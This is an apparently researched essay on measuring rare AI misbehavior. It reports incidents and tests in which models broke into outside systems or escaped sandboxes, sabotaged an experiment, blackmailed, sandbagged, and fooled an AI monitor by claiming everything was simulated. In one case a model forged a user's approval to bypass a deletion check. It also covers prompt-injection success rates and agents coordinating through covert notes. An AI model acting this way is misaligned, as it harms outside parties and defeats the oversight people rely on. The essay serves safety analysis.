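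Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outside system or planting a malicious package, in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was much lower for two newer models, at 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. If each model was run 150 times, chance could shift these figures by six or seven percentage points either way. The difference between the two newer models could then be due to chance, but both took such actions clearly less often than Mythos 5.

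Mythos 5's successors are not clearly better than the models that came before it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 21%, Opus 4.7 scored 22%, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored only 12%. Mythos 5 looks like an outlier, and its successors seem to have returned to roughly the earlier level. Opus 4.7's score is also a reason to be cautious about the test, because that model attacked a real company in four separate runs.

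Anthropic advises caution about the absolute rates because the auditor's attempts to provoke the model probably raised them. In 76% of its runs with severe harm, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors. In a replica, the model is right that the people are not real.

A second set of simulations covered ordinary software work, with tasks that a model couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 attempted this in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models across all the replications, but it reports a higher rate here for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 70%. These results weaken the argument that models behave this way only in hacking exercises, where they are told to attack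 something.

Anthropic also rebuilt a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained to reward hack did in 38% of runs. This result fits the idea that minor reward hacks and serious misbehavior can have a common source in training, although it comes from one altered model and a scenario with easy exploits.

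### Rare triggers and common ones

Anthropic doesn't know how often the conditions in its rebuilt exercise occur in ordinary use, so it can't convert 82% into a risk for customers. The missing number is the frequency of the trigger, the situation that sets off the behavior:

harmful runs = all runs × share with the trigger × share of those that end in harm

The NRC uses the same structure when it multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the probability that the barriers then fail. Resampling and replicas can be used to estimate the last term, but the middle term has to come from records of real use.

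In this invented example, two models each complete ten million runs. When a task is impossible, which happens in one run in 10,000, Model A breaks into an outside system 80% of the time. When a tool fails, which happens in one run in 100, Model B breaks in 0.8% of the time.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with the trigger | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance of a break-in, given the trigger | 80% | 0.8% |
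| Total break-ins | 800 | 800 |
| Triggers to review for each break-in prevented | 1.25 | 125 |
| Break-ins if a new customer's 10,000 runs all have the trigger | 8,000 | 80 |

Both models break into something in 8 of every 100,000 runs, but they need different fixes. Model A's developer should find and remove impossible tasks, or give the model a way to quit. It could even have a person review every case. Model B's developer would waste most of that effort, because the model handles 99,200 of its 100,000 tool failures properly. It should instead block the break-ins themselves, perhaps with tighter network restrictions.

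Model A is also much more dangerous if its circumstances change. A new customer may give it many impossible tasks, or someone may create the trigger on purpose, and the past rate of 8 in 100,000 does not help predict what would follow.

Reruns can distinguish Model A from Model B, but they can also mislead. In 100 reruns from the trigger, Model A would break in about 80 times, while Model B would have a 45% chance of not breaking in at all. An investigator who saw no break-ins might dismiss Model B's original one as a fluke, even though it happens 800 times.

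OpenAI's preliminary experiments found a hundredfold drop when it added its customers' instructions and software, compared with the lighter, generic instructions it uses to evaluate research models. The hacking test stayed the same, so the change was in the last term, the response to the trigger.

A hundredfold reduction is very large, but a fall from 50% to 0.5% would leave a much more serious problem than a fall from 1% to 0.01%. OpenAI also changed the instructions and the software together, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them helped. The protection is also limited to places where someone has installed it.

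### Weaknesses of the method

A model may behave differently in a replica of an incident because it can detect that it is in one. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes an experiment in which Neo Research used a version of Anthropic's misalignment test. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 recognized the scenario and adjusted its responses 60% of the time, compared with 39% for Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

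The resulting error can go in either direction. A model may behave well because it suspects that someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing is real. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating why models misbehave, cites tests in which Google's Gemini models recognized which bad action the researchers were looking for and deliberately took it. The rate of misbehavior in a replica therefore can't be relied on as an upper or lower limit on the real rate. Resampling a real incident reduces the problem because everything before the branch point really happened, but tool results after that point may be invented.

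In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tried to check whether suspecting a test changes how a model behaves. In one of their simulations, an AI agent at a laboratory objects to an experiment that its colleagues have approved. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In 12 runs, it wrote that the scenario might be a test. It sabotaged the experiment in seven of those runs and in four of the other eight. These numbers are too small to show whether suspicion mattered. With only 20 runs, even the overall sabotage rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 74%. The researchers also warn against using the results to rank models, because they had searched for scenarios that produced failures, partly by trying them on Gemini.

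Editing a transcript can introduce errors. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubts or ethical concerns into models' reasoning to discourage blackmail. Handwritten sentences usually had little effect on the outcome, and the models often ignored or quickly overrode them. The researchers had much more success with sentences that they selected by meaning from those the model had generated at that point, which in some cases eliminated blackmail.

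Mythos 5 may have disregarded Anthropic's evidence because the edits seemed out of place, but this is probably not the main explanation, since the same edits changed what the model wrote about its target. Artificial text can also have too much influence. When Anthropic inserted a neutral sentence into the internal research model's reasoning, the model backed off in 14% of reruns instead of 5.5%, although the sentence gave it no new reason to.

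The choice of branch point may matter even more. Anthropic placed Opus 5 at a decisive moment in each of three incident transcripts and sampled one turn. Opus 5 declined to proceed every time in the Mythos 5 transcript but almost never in the internal research model's transcript. A company could make Opus 5 look very safe or very dangerous by publishing only one of these results. It would help to choose the branch points before seeing any results and to report rates from many points along the transcript.

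Some incidents can't be rerun because investigators lack the full transcript, the files as they were at the time or the exact version of the model, or because an outside website has since changed. METR, for example, couldn't restart the OpenAI agents that set up the first message board because it lacked the transcripts.

Even with good records, investigators can disagree about the result. *Why Did My Model Do That?* reports experiments on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. It concludes that unclear instructions fully explained this behavior in two models, including OpenAI's o3. A researcher who worked on an earlier study of o3 objected that confusion did not fully explain the behavior, and that the earlier study had tested more variations, including what the model was told about the consequences of a high score. Reruns can show which changes to a situation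 affect a model's behavior, but people still have to decide which changes to try and what to call the cause.

### Anecdotes, apes and control conditions

Much of the evidence about AI misbehavior still consists of striking transcripts that nobody has rerun. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares this with research in the 1960s and 1970s that seemed to show apes learning human language. The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers collected many such stories without asking how often an ape would produce an apt combination by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then documented every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs, and funding for the field collapsed.

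Summerfield and colleagues at AISI see similar weaknesses in research on scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals the developer did not intend. One of their examples is the widely repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and lied to get past a test meant to block bots. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit, and did the browsing because the model couldn't.

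They recommend that researchers report how often a behavior occurred and in what circumstances, and include control conditions that leave out the suspected cause. They compare a single transcript to one occasion when a tennis player wrongly calls an opponent's serve out. An observer can't tell from one bad call whether the player cheated or made a mistake, but might be able to tell from a long record of calls.

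In one blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4.1 was told to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing that instruction reduced the blackmail rate from 86% to 18%. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists this among ten cases of alarming behavior with less alarming explanations, such as confusion over conflicting instructions. These cases were selected to illustrate that point, so they don't show how often incidents have such explanations. Behavior with a less alarming explanation can still be a serious hazard, for example if an agent breaks into a hospital because it mistakes the hospital for a puzzle.

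Defenders of the research on scheming accept much of this but argue that the need for controls depends on the claim being made. Researchers need controls to estimate how likely a model is to misbehave, because almost any model will misbehave if the instructions push it hard enough. But one clear violation is enough to refute a claim that a model always follows its rules. This is a fair defense of existence proofs, as long as nobody cites them as evidence of how often models misbehave.

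Another reply is that people should act on weak evidence because the possible harm is so great. Summerfield and colleagues answer that the stakes should not affect how anyone assesses the evidence. Both positions can be right, since a regulator may reasonably ground an aircraft over a 5% risk of a fatal flaw but should still report the risk as 5%. The critics also concede that AI models improve so quickly that waiting for every possible control could make a study much less useful.

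Anthropic's incidents suggest that the criticism also applies to reassuring anecdotes. The most misleading anecdote of July described a model that recognized a real company and stopped.

Researchers have begun to build the controlled tests that the critics wanted. *SchemeArena* (2026) systematically varies features of a scenario and tests separately whether models scheme on their own and whether they can scheme when given guidance. It uses the same simulated tools for every model and setting, which makes the comparisons cleaner. But such tests can only vary features that someone has thought to include. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It added one to its standard tests because real incidents had shown that this combination mattered.

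## Estimating the rate of rare misbehavior from large samples

Anthropic's reruns measured how often a model misbehaves once a particular situation has arisen. To predict how many incidents will occur, a developer also needs the overall rate across all its runs, which it can get only by counting. AI developers can count far more trials than an airline or a nuclear plant can, since they may have hundreds of millions of transcripts. But serious misbehavior is so rare that even a collection that large may contain only a few cases, which makes the estimated rate very uncertain.

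### What a few events can establish

Suppose a developer runs a model 1,000 times and sees no misbehavior. If the model misbehaves in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing nothing in n independent runs is:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If each run independently goes wrong with probability p, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 1,000 clean runs, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million clean runs, or about 4.7 million runs if one of them went wrong.

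A single event also gives an imprecise estimate of the rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which is Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards, reports that in one of thousands of trials run by an outside partner, the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox to read files it should not have been able to reach. If there were 5,000 trials, the estimated rate is one in 5,000, but the 95% interval around one event is 0.025 to 5.6 events, for AI runs as for flights, so the true rate could be anywhere from one in 200,000 to one in 900. The partner learned more by searching its older records, which showed that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing on the same test.

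Comparing two rare rates is harder than estimating one. In another test, an automated attacker tried to take control of models by planting hidden instructions in on-screen content. It succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 and five of 2,800 against Claude Opus 5. The second rate is two and a half times the first, but if the models were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 45% of the time. Anthropic treats the difference as noise. All five successes against Opus 5 came from one of the 14 scenarios, so they may reflect a single weakness.

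### How the starting assumption can decide the answer

Bayesian statistics combines new evidence with an assumption about the rate that someone held beforehand. One simple way to express that assumption is as a set of imaginary earlier runs. Someone who starts from one event in 100 runs, and then sees k events in n real runs, would estimate the rate as:

(1 + k) ÷ (100 + n)

In this invented example, a worried engineer starts from one event in 100 runs and a relaxed one starts from one in a million.

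| Evidence | Worried engineer's estimate | Relaxed engineer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| No events in 1,000 runs | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 1,001,000 |
| One event in 1,000 runs | 1 in 550 | 1 in 500,500 |
| 1,000 events in 1,000,000 runs | 1 in 999 | 1 in 1,998 |

After 1,000 runs with one event, the engineers' estimates of the rate still differ by a factor of about 900. The estimates come within a factor of two of each other only after a million runs and a thousand events, which is too many events to call the behavior isolated.

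The relaxed engineer still has reason for concern, because under the original assumption the chance of seeing even one event in 1,000 runs was only about one in 1,000. When something that unlikely happens, it is sensible to check where the assumption came from, and applying the formula doesn't do that.

### Six runs in 141,006, or seven in about 481 million

Anthropic has searched its transcripts twice for cases in which Claude broke into real systems. In July, it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents involving six runs. After finding a fourth incident in August, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, many tests unrelated to hacking, and logs from agents that other agents had started.

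| | First search | Wider search |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 141,006 | About 481 million |
| Runs with a break-in | 6 | 7 |
| Rate per run | 1 in 23,500 | 1 in 69 million |
| 95% interval for that rate | 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 170 million to 1 in 33 million |
| Separate incidents | 3 | 4 |
| Rate per incident | 1 in 47,000 | 1 in 120 million |

The second rate per run is nearly 3,000 times lower than the first, although Claude's conduct was the same. The difference comes almost entirely from the denominator. Fewer than 2% of the transcripts in the wider search showed enough signs of internet access for Anthropic to examine them further. In most of the others, Claude probably had no chance to break into anything outside its test environment, so including them lowers the rate without showing that Claude is less likely to misbehave when it has the chance.

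The lower figure suggests that Anthropic's files don't contain dozens more break-ins like these, but it would be misleading to tell a customer that Claude has a one in 69 million chance of attacking a real company. The higher figure is closer to a measure of Claude's behavior because it covers hacking tests where an attack was at least conceivable.

Even a rate of one in 23,500 may greatly understate the rate under the conditions that led to the incidents. In all four, the model had a hacking task, an open connection and no stated limits on where it could look. If only 600 of the 141,006 runs had met all three conditions, the rate among them would have been 1%. When Anthropic simulated such a situation, its worst model did something severely harmful in 82% of runs.

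The intervals in the table are also too narrow because they treat the runs as independent. In four of the seven runs, Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, which shared its name with a fictional one. A different fictional name might have prevented all four attacks. Counting incidents instead of runs reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the same outside company built all four exercises.

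### What a search can miss

A count of AI incidents, like a count of ASRS reports, depends on the share of incidents that become known. Anthropic's first search, which relied on AI agents, missed the January incident and some of the runs that belonged in the denominator of the rate.

For the wider search, Anthropic first scanned every transcript for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found the four known incidents again, but no others as severe. This is encouraging but limited evidence that the search is thorough, because a search that catches only half of such incidents would still have a 6% chance of finding all four.

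The unknown incidents may also be harder to find than the known ones. The reviewer was an AI model, and Claude Mythos 5's claims to be in a simulation had already misled another AI monitor into overlooking almost all of its actions. The reviewer could similarly miss incidents in transcripts where the model gave a convincing excuse.

Before July, the chances of noticing an incident were much lower. Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk evaluations but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterward. If a company reviews one transcript in ten, it has at most a 10% chance of noticing an incident in any particular run, however good the reviewer is.

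### Rates from routine monitoring

Anthropic also monitors its models when its own staff use them, and it publishes upper limits on how often it finds certain kinds of misbehavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives such a limit for cover-ups in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. The figures for later models are shares of "completions", which are usually single responses from the model.

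| Model and date of report | Behavior | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier versions (April 2026) | Clear cover-ups | Below 1 in 1,000,000 transcripts |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately | Below 1 in 10,000 completions |
| Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Working around safety filters or broken permission checks | Below 1 in 10,000 completions |
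| Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Preparing to launch other agents with permission checks turned off | Below 1 in 100,000 completions |

In one of the Fable 5.1 cases, the model needed a user's explicit approval to delete something. It supplied a quotation beginning "Bypass limit for deletes please", which the user never wrote.

These limits are too loose to show whether models are improving. Anthropic calls Opus 5's rate comparable to that of Mythos 5, but "below 1 in 10,000" could mean 1 in 11,000 or 1 in a million. Comparison is also harder because a rate per completion can be much lower than a rate per run. If a long run contains 200 completions, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of misbehavior, about 1 run in 50 will include misbehavior.

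Even a rate of one in 10,000 would produce 100,000 cases a day in a service that generates a billion completions a day. The rate in public use may be quite different from the rate in staff use, and most cases would be minor, but a developer can't assume that misbehavior this rare will go unnoticed. Mythos Preview had a limited release, yet Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them with earlier versions.

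Anthropic described Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model so far and probably its greatest alignment risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs. People gave the model harder tasks and more access, and checked its work less often. The rate of misbehavior per task could therefore fall while total harm rose.

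The definition of misbehavior can change a rate as much as the denominator does, so a company could honestly publish very different cheating rates for the same model. For example, during training on coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 cheated and was rewarded for it in about 0.06% of episodes. On a partly different set of tasks, Anthropic's classifier flagged attempts to cheat in roughly 20% of episodes.

A model with a low overall rate of misbehavior can still behave badly in some situations. Anthropic gave its models computer tasks that began at a login screen but didn't give them a password. Every production model tried to find or guess a login in every run, because some training tasks had accidentally rewarded this.

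### Extrapolating from close encounters to crashes

Traffic engineers have another way to estimate rates that are too low to observe directly. An intersection may go years without a serious crash, but drivers there have close encounters every day. Engineers film the traffic and measure the time between one vehicle leaving the spot where two paths cross and another reaching it. When this gap shrinks to zero, the vehicles collide.

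Suppose that in a year the cameras record 1,000 gaps shorter than 2 seconds, 100 shorter than 1.5 seconds, 10 shorter than 1 second and 1 shorter than half a second. Each time the threshold drops by half a second, the count falls by a factor of ten. If the pattern continues down to a gap of zero, which is a crash, there will be 0.1 crashes per year, or one every ten years.

Heinrich's ratio would give every workplace the same number of serious accidents for each minor one. In the traffic method, engineers instead measure how quickly encounters become rarer as they get closer, and they can do this separately for every intersection. They fit a standard curve to the closest encounters and extend it to a collision. Extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics, helps justify this extrapolation by showing that, under fairly general conditions, the most extreme values of a random quantity follow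 one of a few such curves.

The result is very sensitive to the shape of the curve. If the number of gaps fell by a factor of five instead of ten with each half-second, the same 1,000 encounters would imply 16 times as many crashes.

Praprut Songchitruksa and Andrew Tarko tested the method in *The Extreme Value Theory Approach to Safety Estimation* (2006). They used close encounters to estimate how often vehicles would collide at right angles at intersections with traffic lights, then compared the estimates with crash records. At seven of 12 intersections, the estimate fell within the statistical range of the recorded crashes. This is a modest success, since crash counts at a single intersection are small and their ranges are therefore wide. The estimates were also imprecise because the observation periods were short. Songchitruksa and Tarko calculated that three to six weeks of observation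 would give about the same precision as four years of crash records.

### Forecasting the riskiest query

An AI model's transcript doesn't show a gap in seconds, but researchers can measure how close a model came to misbehaving in another way. A model that refuses a dangerous request may have had a one in 50 chance of answering it, or a one in a billion chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They used it to predict misbehavior that hadn't yet appeared in their tests:

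1. They took a random sample of 100 to 1,000 queries.
2. For each query, they estimated the probability p that the model would show the behavior. They did this by generating many answers or by reading the probability of a particular answer directly from the model.
3. They converted each probability into a score, −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier queries.
4. They took the ten highest scores and fitted a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that scored at least as high.
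5. They extended the line to a share of 1/n, which gave a forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 queries has a one in 10<sup>8</sup> chance of producing the behavior, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10<sup>4</sup> chance. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a one in 100 chance and the riskiest of 100,000 a one in ten chance. An ordinary test that ran each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly not have produced the behavior.

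Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on two kinds of behavior: giving out information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and choosing misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, such as answers that would increase the model's power or keep it from being shut down. In the multiple-choice tests, they varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that adapt a model to a job such as sales or medicine. They had up to 100,000 queries or prompts for each forecast, so they could check it against results from a much larger set than the sample behind it.

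The table converts their average errors into factors, so an error of 10 means the forecast was typically ten times too high or too low. The simpler method fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries instead of focusing on the riskiest.

| What they forecast | Extreme-value method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a specific harmful answer to the riskiest query | 50 | 250 |
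| Share of queries that often draw out a key piece of harmful information (from 1,000 queries) | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one specific harmful answer across all queries (from 1,000 queries) | 20 | 320 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 | 13,000 |

The extreme-value method was clearly better, but its average error was still large, at 50-fold. An error of that size matters less when the true probability is one in a billion, since a developer would hardly act differently if the estimate were one in 20 million. Accuracy also improved with more data. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, they were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they would falsely reassure a developer. Across the tests of the riskiest query, the extreme-value method underestimated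 the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

The third row of the table is about risk that can build up over many queries, even if no single query is especially risky. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63%.

The largest of these extrapolations covered a factor of about 1,000. Jones and colleagues thought the method could extend to billions of queries, which they said would require only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, because going from 100,000 queries to a billion adds another factor of 10,000, and in a related experiment their forecasts became less accurate the further they extrapolated.

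They also suggested tracking the highest elicitation probability during real use, as a warning that a model was getting closer to misbehaving. Anthropic's later system cards still mostly report how often monitors caught something. The card for Fable 5.1 says that some behaviors are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterize well, and calls this an inherent limitation of behavioral testing.

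That limitation is easier to accept for agents than for chatbots. Jones and colleagues could measure the probability of a short answer in one step, but a break-in may take an agent hundreds of actions over many hours. Researchers can restart a transcript at one decision and estimate the probability of misbehavior at that point. To apply the full method, they would have to repeat this for a random sample of situations and find a way to combine many decisions into one score.

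### When a small sample misleads about a large one

Both the rule of three and extreme-value methods assume that future cases will resemble the ones in the sample. This assumption fails if the extreme cases have a different cause. Most drivers in close encounters brake or swerve, so we may learn little from those encounters about drivers who fall asleep. Similarly, an agent's many small workarounds may come from persistence, while deliberate sabotage might need a motive that none of the small cases involve. Extending a curve through the workarounds would then not give a reliable estimate of the rate of sabotage, even if the result were precise.

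A model could also have a reason to keep its misbehavior out of the sample. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) considers a model that avoids acting because it can't risk getting caught, or that acts only in ways that would go unnoticed for many months. A long clean record would be weak evidence against this, since such a model would produce the same record. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that models up to Claude Opus 4.6 were doing this without earlier failures that would have given a warning. It found it more plausible that a model might misbehave only in rare contexts, some of which could also offer an opportunity to do great harm.

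A model's suspicion that it is being tested can have a similar effect, even if the model has no long-term plan. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed internal signs that the model took the situation for a test and let this influence a substantive choice. The figure was 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can adjust a misbehavior rate measured in tests to predict the rate in ordinary use.

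The way people use a model can also change after release. Jones and colleagues didn't examine this problem because they drew their test queries and their larger set from the same source. Attackers make the problem worse because they look for whatever works. In coding tests of Fable 5.1 without extra protection, an automated attacker that planted hidden instructions succeeded in 9% of attempts. A stronger version of the attacker succeeded in 57% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios, so the 9% rate depended on the attacker as much as on the model. The successful attacks were against an older model that answers some requests in Fable 5.1's place.

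Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models' tendencies might change suddenly with scale, so even a very precise misbehavior rate for one model may not apply to its successor.

A large number of runs can contain much less information than it seems. Suppose a developer runs a model a million times across the same 100 tasks and sees no misbehavior. If the model's behavior depends mostly on the task, the developer has tested 100 situations rather than a million. The rule of three then puts the upper bound on misbehavior at 3% of tasks, rather than 3 in a million runs.

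When agents communicate, one agent's behavior can affect another's. If OpenAI's agents had acted independently, each with a one in 10,000 chance of attacking Hugging Face, only a few of the tens of thousands of agents would have attacked. About 700 did, many after reading messages from the others. Testing any number of agents separately would not have revealed this risk, because they would have had no messages from other agents to read.

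## Which assumptions of accident theory hold for AI

The NRC's analysts could score the risk from the loose nut at Calvert Cliffs because they already knew a lot about the plant and could assume that a pump behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it. For an AI model, some of the method's assumptions are much more likely to hold than others.

### Three accounts of how accidents happen

Safety researchers disagree about why accidents happen, and so about what a single odd event means. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) gives an example from a hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project and a campaign to persuade a maintainer to give approval.

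An investigator who follows James Reason's Swiss cheese model would ask which layers of defense failed in the AISI test and which remained. A careful maintainer, for instance, might have rejected the malicious code. The event is less worrying if the remaining layers were sound.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was less hopeful about adding layers. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems have parts that interact in ways nobody foresaw, and are so tightly coupled that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Such systems will occasionally have accidents whatever their owners do, and an extra safety device can make matters worse by adding interactions. On this view, an odd event is a sign that the system can behave in ways its designers didn't expect. Repairing that fault achieves little, because the next accident will come from a different combination of failures.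 OpenAI's package service fits this description well, since nobody expected a tool for installing software to be used as a message board.

Perrow's theory is hard to test because there is no agreed measure of complexity or coupling. He wanted the United States to abandon nuclear power, but its commercial reactors have not had another core-damage accident since. Owners can apparently make such systems safer than he expected.

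Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a control problem. In her account, an accident happens when nothing enforces a limit that the system needs, which can happen even if every part works as designed. Kroll and colleagues take this view and criticize the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failures are random.

Leveson's account fits the AISI test best, because no part of the system was broken. Bhushan points out that the test environment worked as its builders intended, so the agents didn't have to escape from anything. They could do more than they were authorized to do.

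### A hazard analysis in Leveson's style

Leveson's method for finding hazards is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied it to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, has some access to the internet and may not be trustworthy. The analysis has four stages:

1. List the losses that the people involved want to avoid, and the hazards that could lead to them. Mylius listed six losses to the company, including stolen research and damage to its reputation.
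2. Map who or what controls each process, and what feedback they get. A controller can be a person, a program or an AI model.
3. For each control action, ask whether it could cause a hazard if nobody takes it, if someone takes it when they shouldn't, if it comes at the wrong time, or if it lasts too long or ends too soon.
4. Work out how each of these could come about.

Shutting down the agent is an important safeguard, but it fails if the responsible team acts too late. A list of broken parts would leave out this failure, because the off switch works.

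The hazards listed in Mylius's September 2025 analysis include an agent that creates unauthorized communication channels and an agent that stores information in files to preserve it through a memory reset. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents did something similar when they left notes for each other on the package service.

Matches like this are easy to find afterward. Mylius worked from a list of 18 hazards, and STPA doesn't assign probabilities, so OpenAI could not have used the analysis to decide which hazard to deal with first. But a developer with such a list might at least have been looking for notes between agents in May.

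The method also takes fairly little labor. Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in existing services. Google judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, although that judgment also came after the incidents.

### The hazard persists

An event is a useful warning only if the hazard is still there afterward. The NTSB's finding about the DC-10's door applied to every aircraft with that door, though some doors were easier to close wrongly than others. Copies of an AI model share their weights, so if one copy breaks into a company's systems, every other copy has the same chance of doing so in the same situation.

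Ordinary software is the closest precedent for AI. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, killed or injured several patients with overdoses caused partly by software faults. Every machine with the same software had the same faults, so an overdose at one hospital was evidence about the machines at all the others. According to Kroll and colleagues, operators and regulators discounted the incidents because they were too confident in the design.

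The inference is strong for one model but may not apply to the next. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, while AI developers replace their models within months. Anthropic had released several newer models by the time it found the incident from January 2026.

The hazard can vary greatly between models. Anthropic reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, a figure that appears to come from the same AISI test that Bhushan describes. If so, the other models took such actions in only one of 79 runs, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The hazard may also be decreasing. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

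However, a new model is often trained in much the same way as the old one. Developers reuse tasks, graders and test environments, and a flaw in any of these can produce the same behavior in successive models. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 exploited their sandbox in the same way on the same test.

Developers can check whether a hazard has survived by running each new model through a replica of every known incident before release. This costs much less than recreating a crash to test a new aircraft door. Failing the test confirms that the hazard remains, though the fault may still appear in a slightly different situation even if the model passes.

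### Barriers fail independently

An event tree can make a system look very safe by multiplying several small probabilities. This is misleading when barriers share a weakness, as they did in the Browns Ferry fire, so nuclear engineers adjust for it using records of equipment that failed together. Kroll and colleagues, drawing on Perrow, warn that organizations still tend to accept manufacturers' low failure probabilities for parts, multiply them and then ignore the risk.

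This problem is particularly severe for AI developers because one model can do many jobs. It may write a program, review it, monitor the agent that runs it and search the logs for trouble afterward. In the company Mylius analyzed, one monitor is a second copy of the agent, and Mylius says the two might be able to collude.

Copies of a model may all find the same bad argument convincing, so they can fail together without colluding. When Anthropic tried an AI monitor on its incident transcripts, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's explanation that everything was simulated. If a developer had earlier found that this monitor missed 5% of bad actions in ordinary tests and used that figure in an event tree, the tree would understate the chance of missing a bad action in an incident like this one by a factor of about 20.

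A different, less capable monitor would probably make different mistakes, but it might not understand what a more capable agent was doing. Mylius's company uses both kinds of monitor and a human auditor.

Human checks may also depend on the model. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that repeated good experiences can lead people to rely on an AI system more than the evidence justifies, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct this. If so, people will check a model less carefully as it becomes more reliable, and its rare failures will be more likely to get through. The paper offers a framework rather than measurements, but the controllers at Reagan airport seem to have come to trust separation by sight in much the same way.

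The most convincing answer to this problem is to use some barriers that don't depend on a model's judgment. A blocked network connection stays blocked whatever the agent writes. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend letting a model propose a high-risk action but having something outside the model authorize it, with a separate way to verify the request. The July incident gives this approach some support, since Hugging Face, with its own staff and tools, detected an intrusion that OpenAI's monitoring had missed.

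Developers could also measure how dependent their barriers are on one another. They can run an agent and its monitor through the same thousand scenarios and count how often both fail, whereas nuclear plant operators can't stage a thousand emergencies to test their generators.

### The accident and its path are known in advance

Every score in the NRC's program is a probability of core damage. Core damage is a useful endpoint because most paths to a large release of radiation pass through it, and analysts who stop there don't have to model the weather or evacuation plans.

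AI has no agreed equivalent. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the deaths or financial losses it could cause, but a mass poisoning and a power grid collapse may have no steps in common. Newtalk's *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's framework for assessing dangerous capabilities and later resigned, said the industry can't even clearly define alignment, meaning how to train AI to respect human values.

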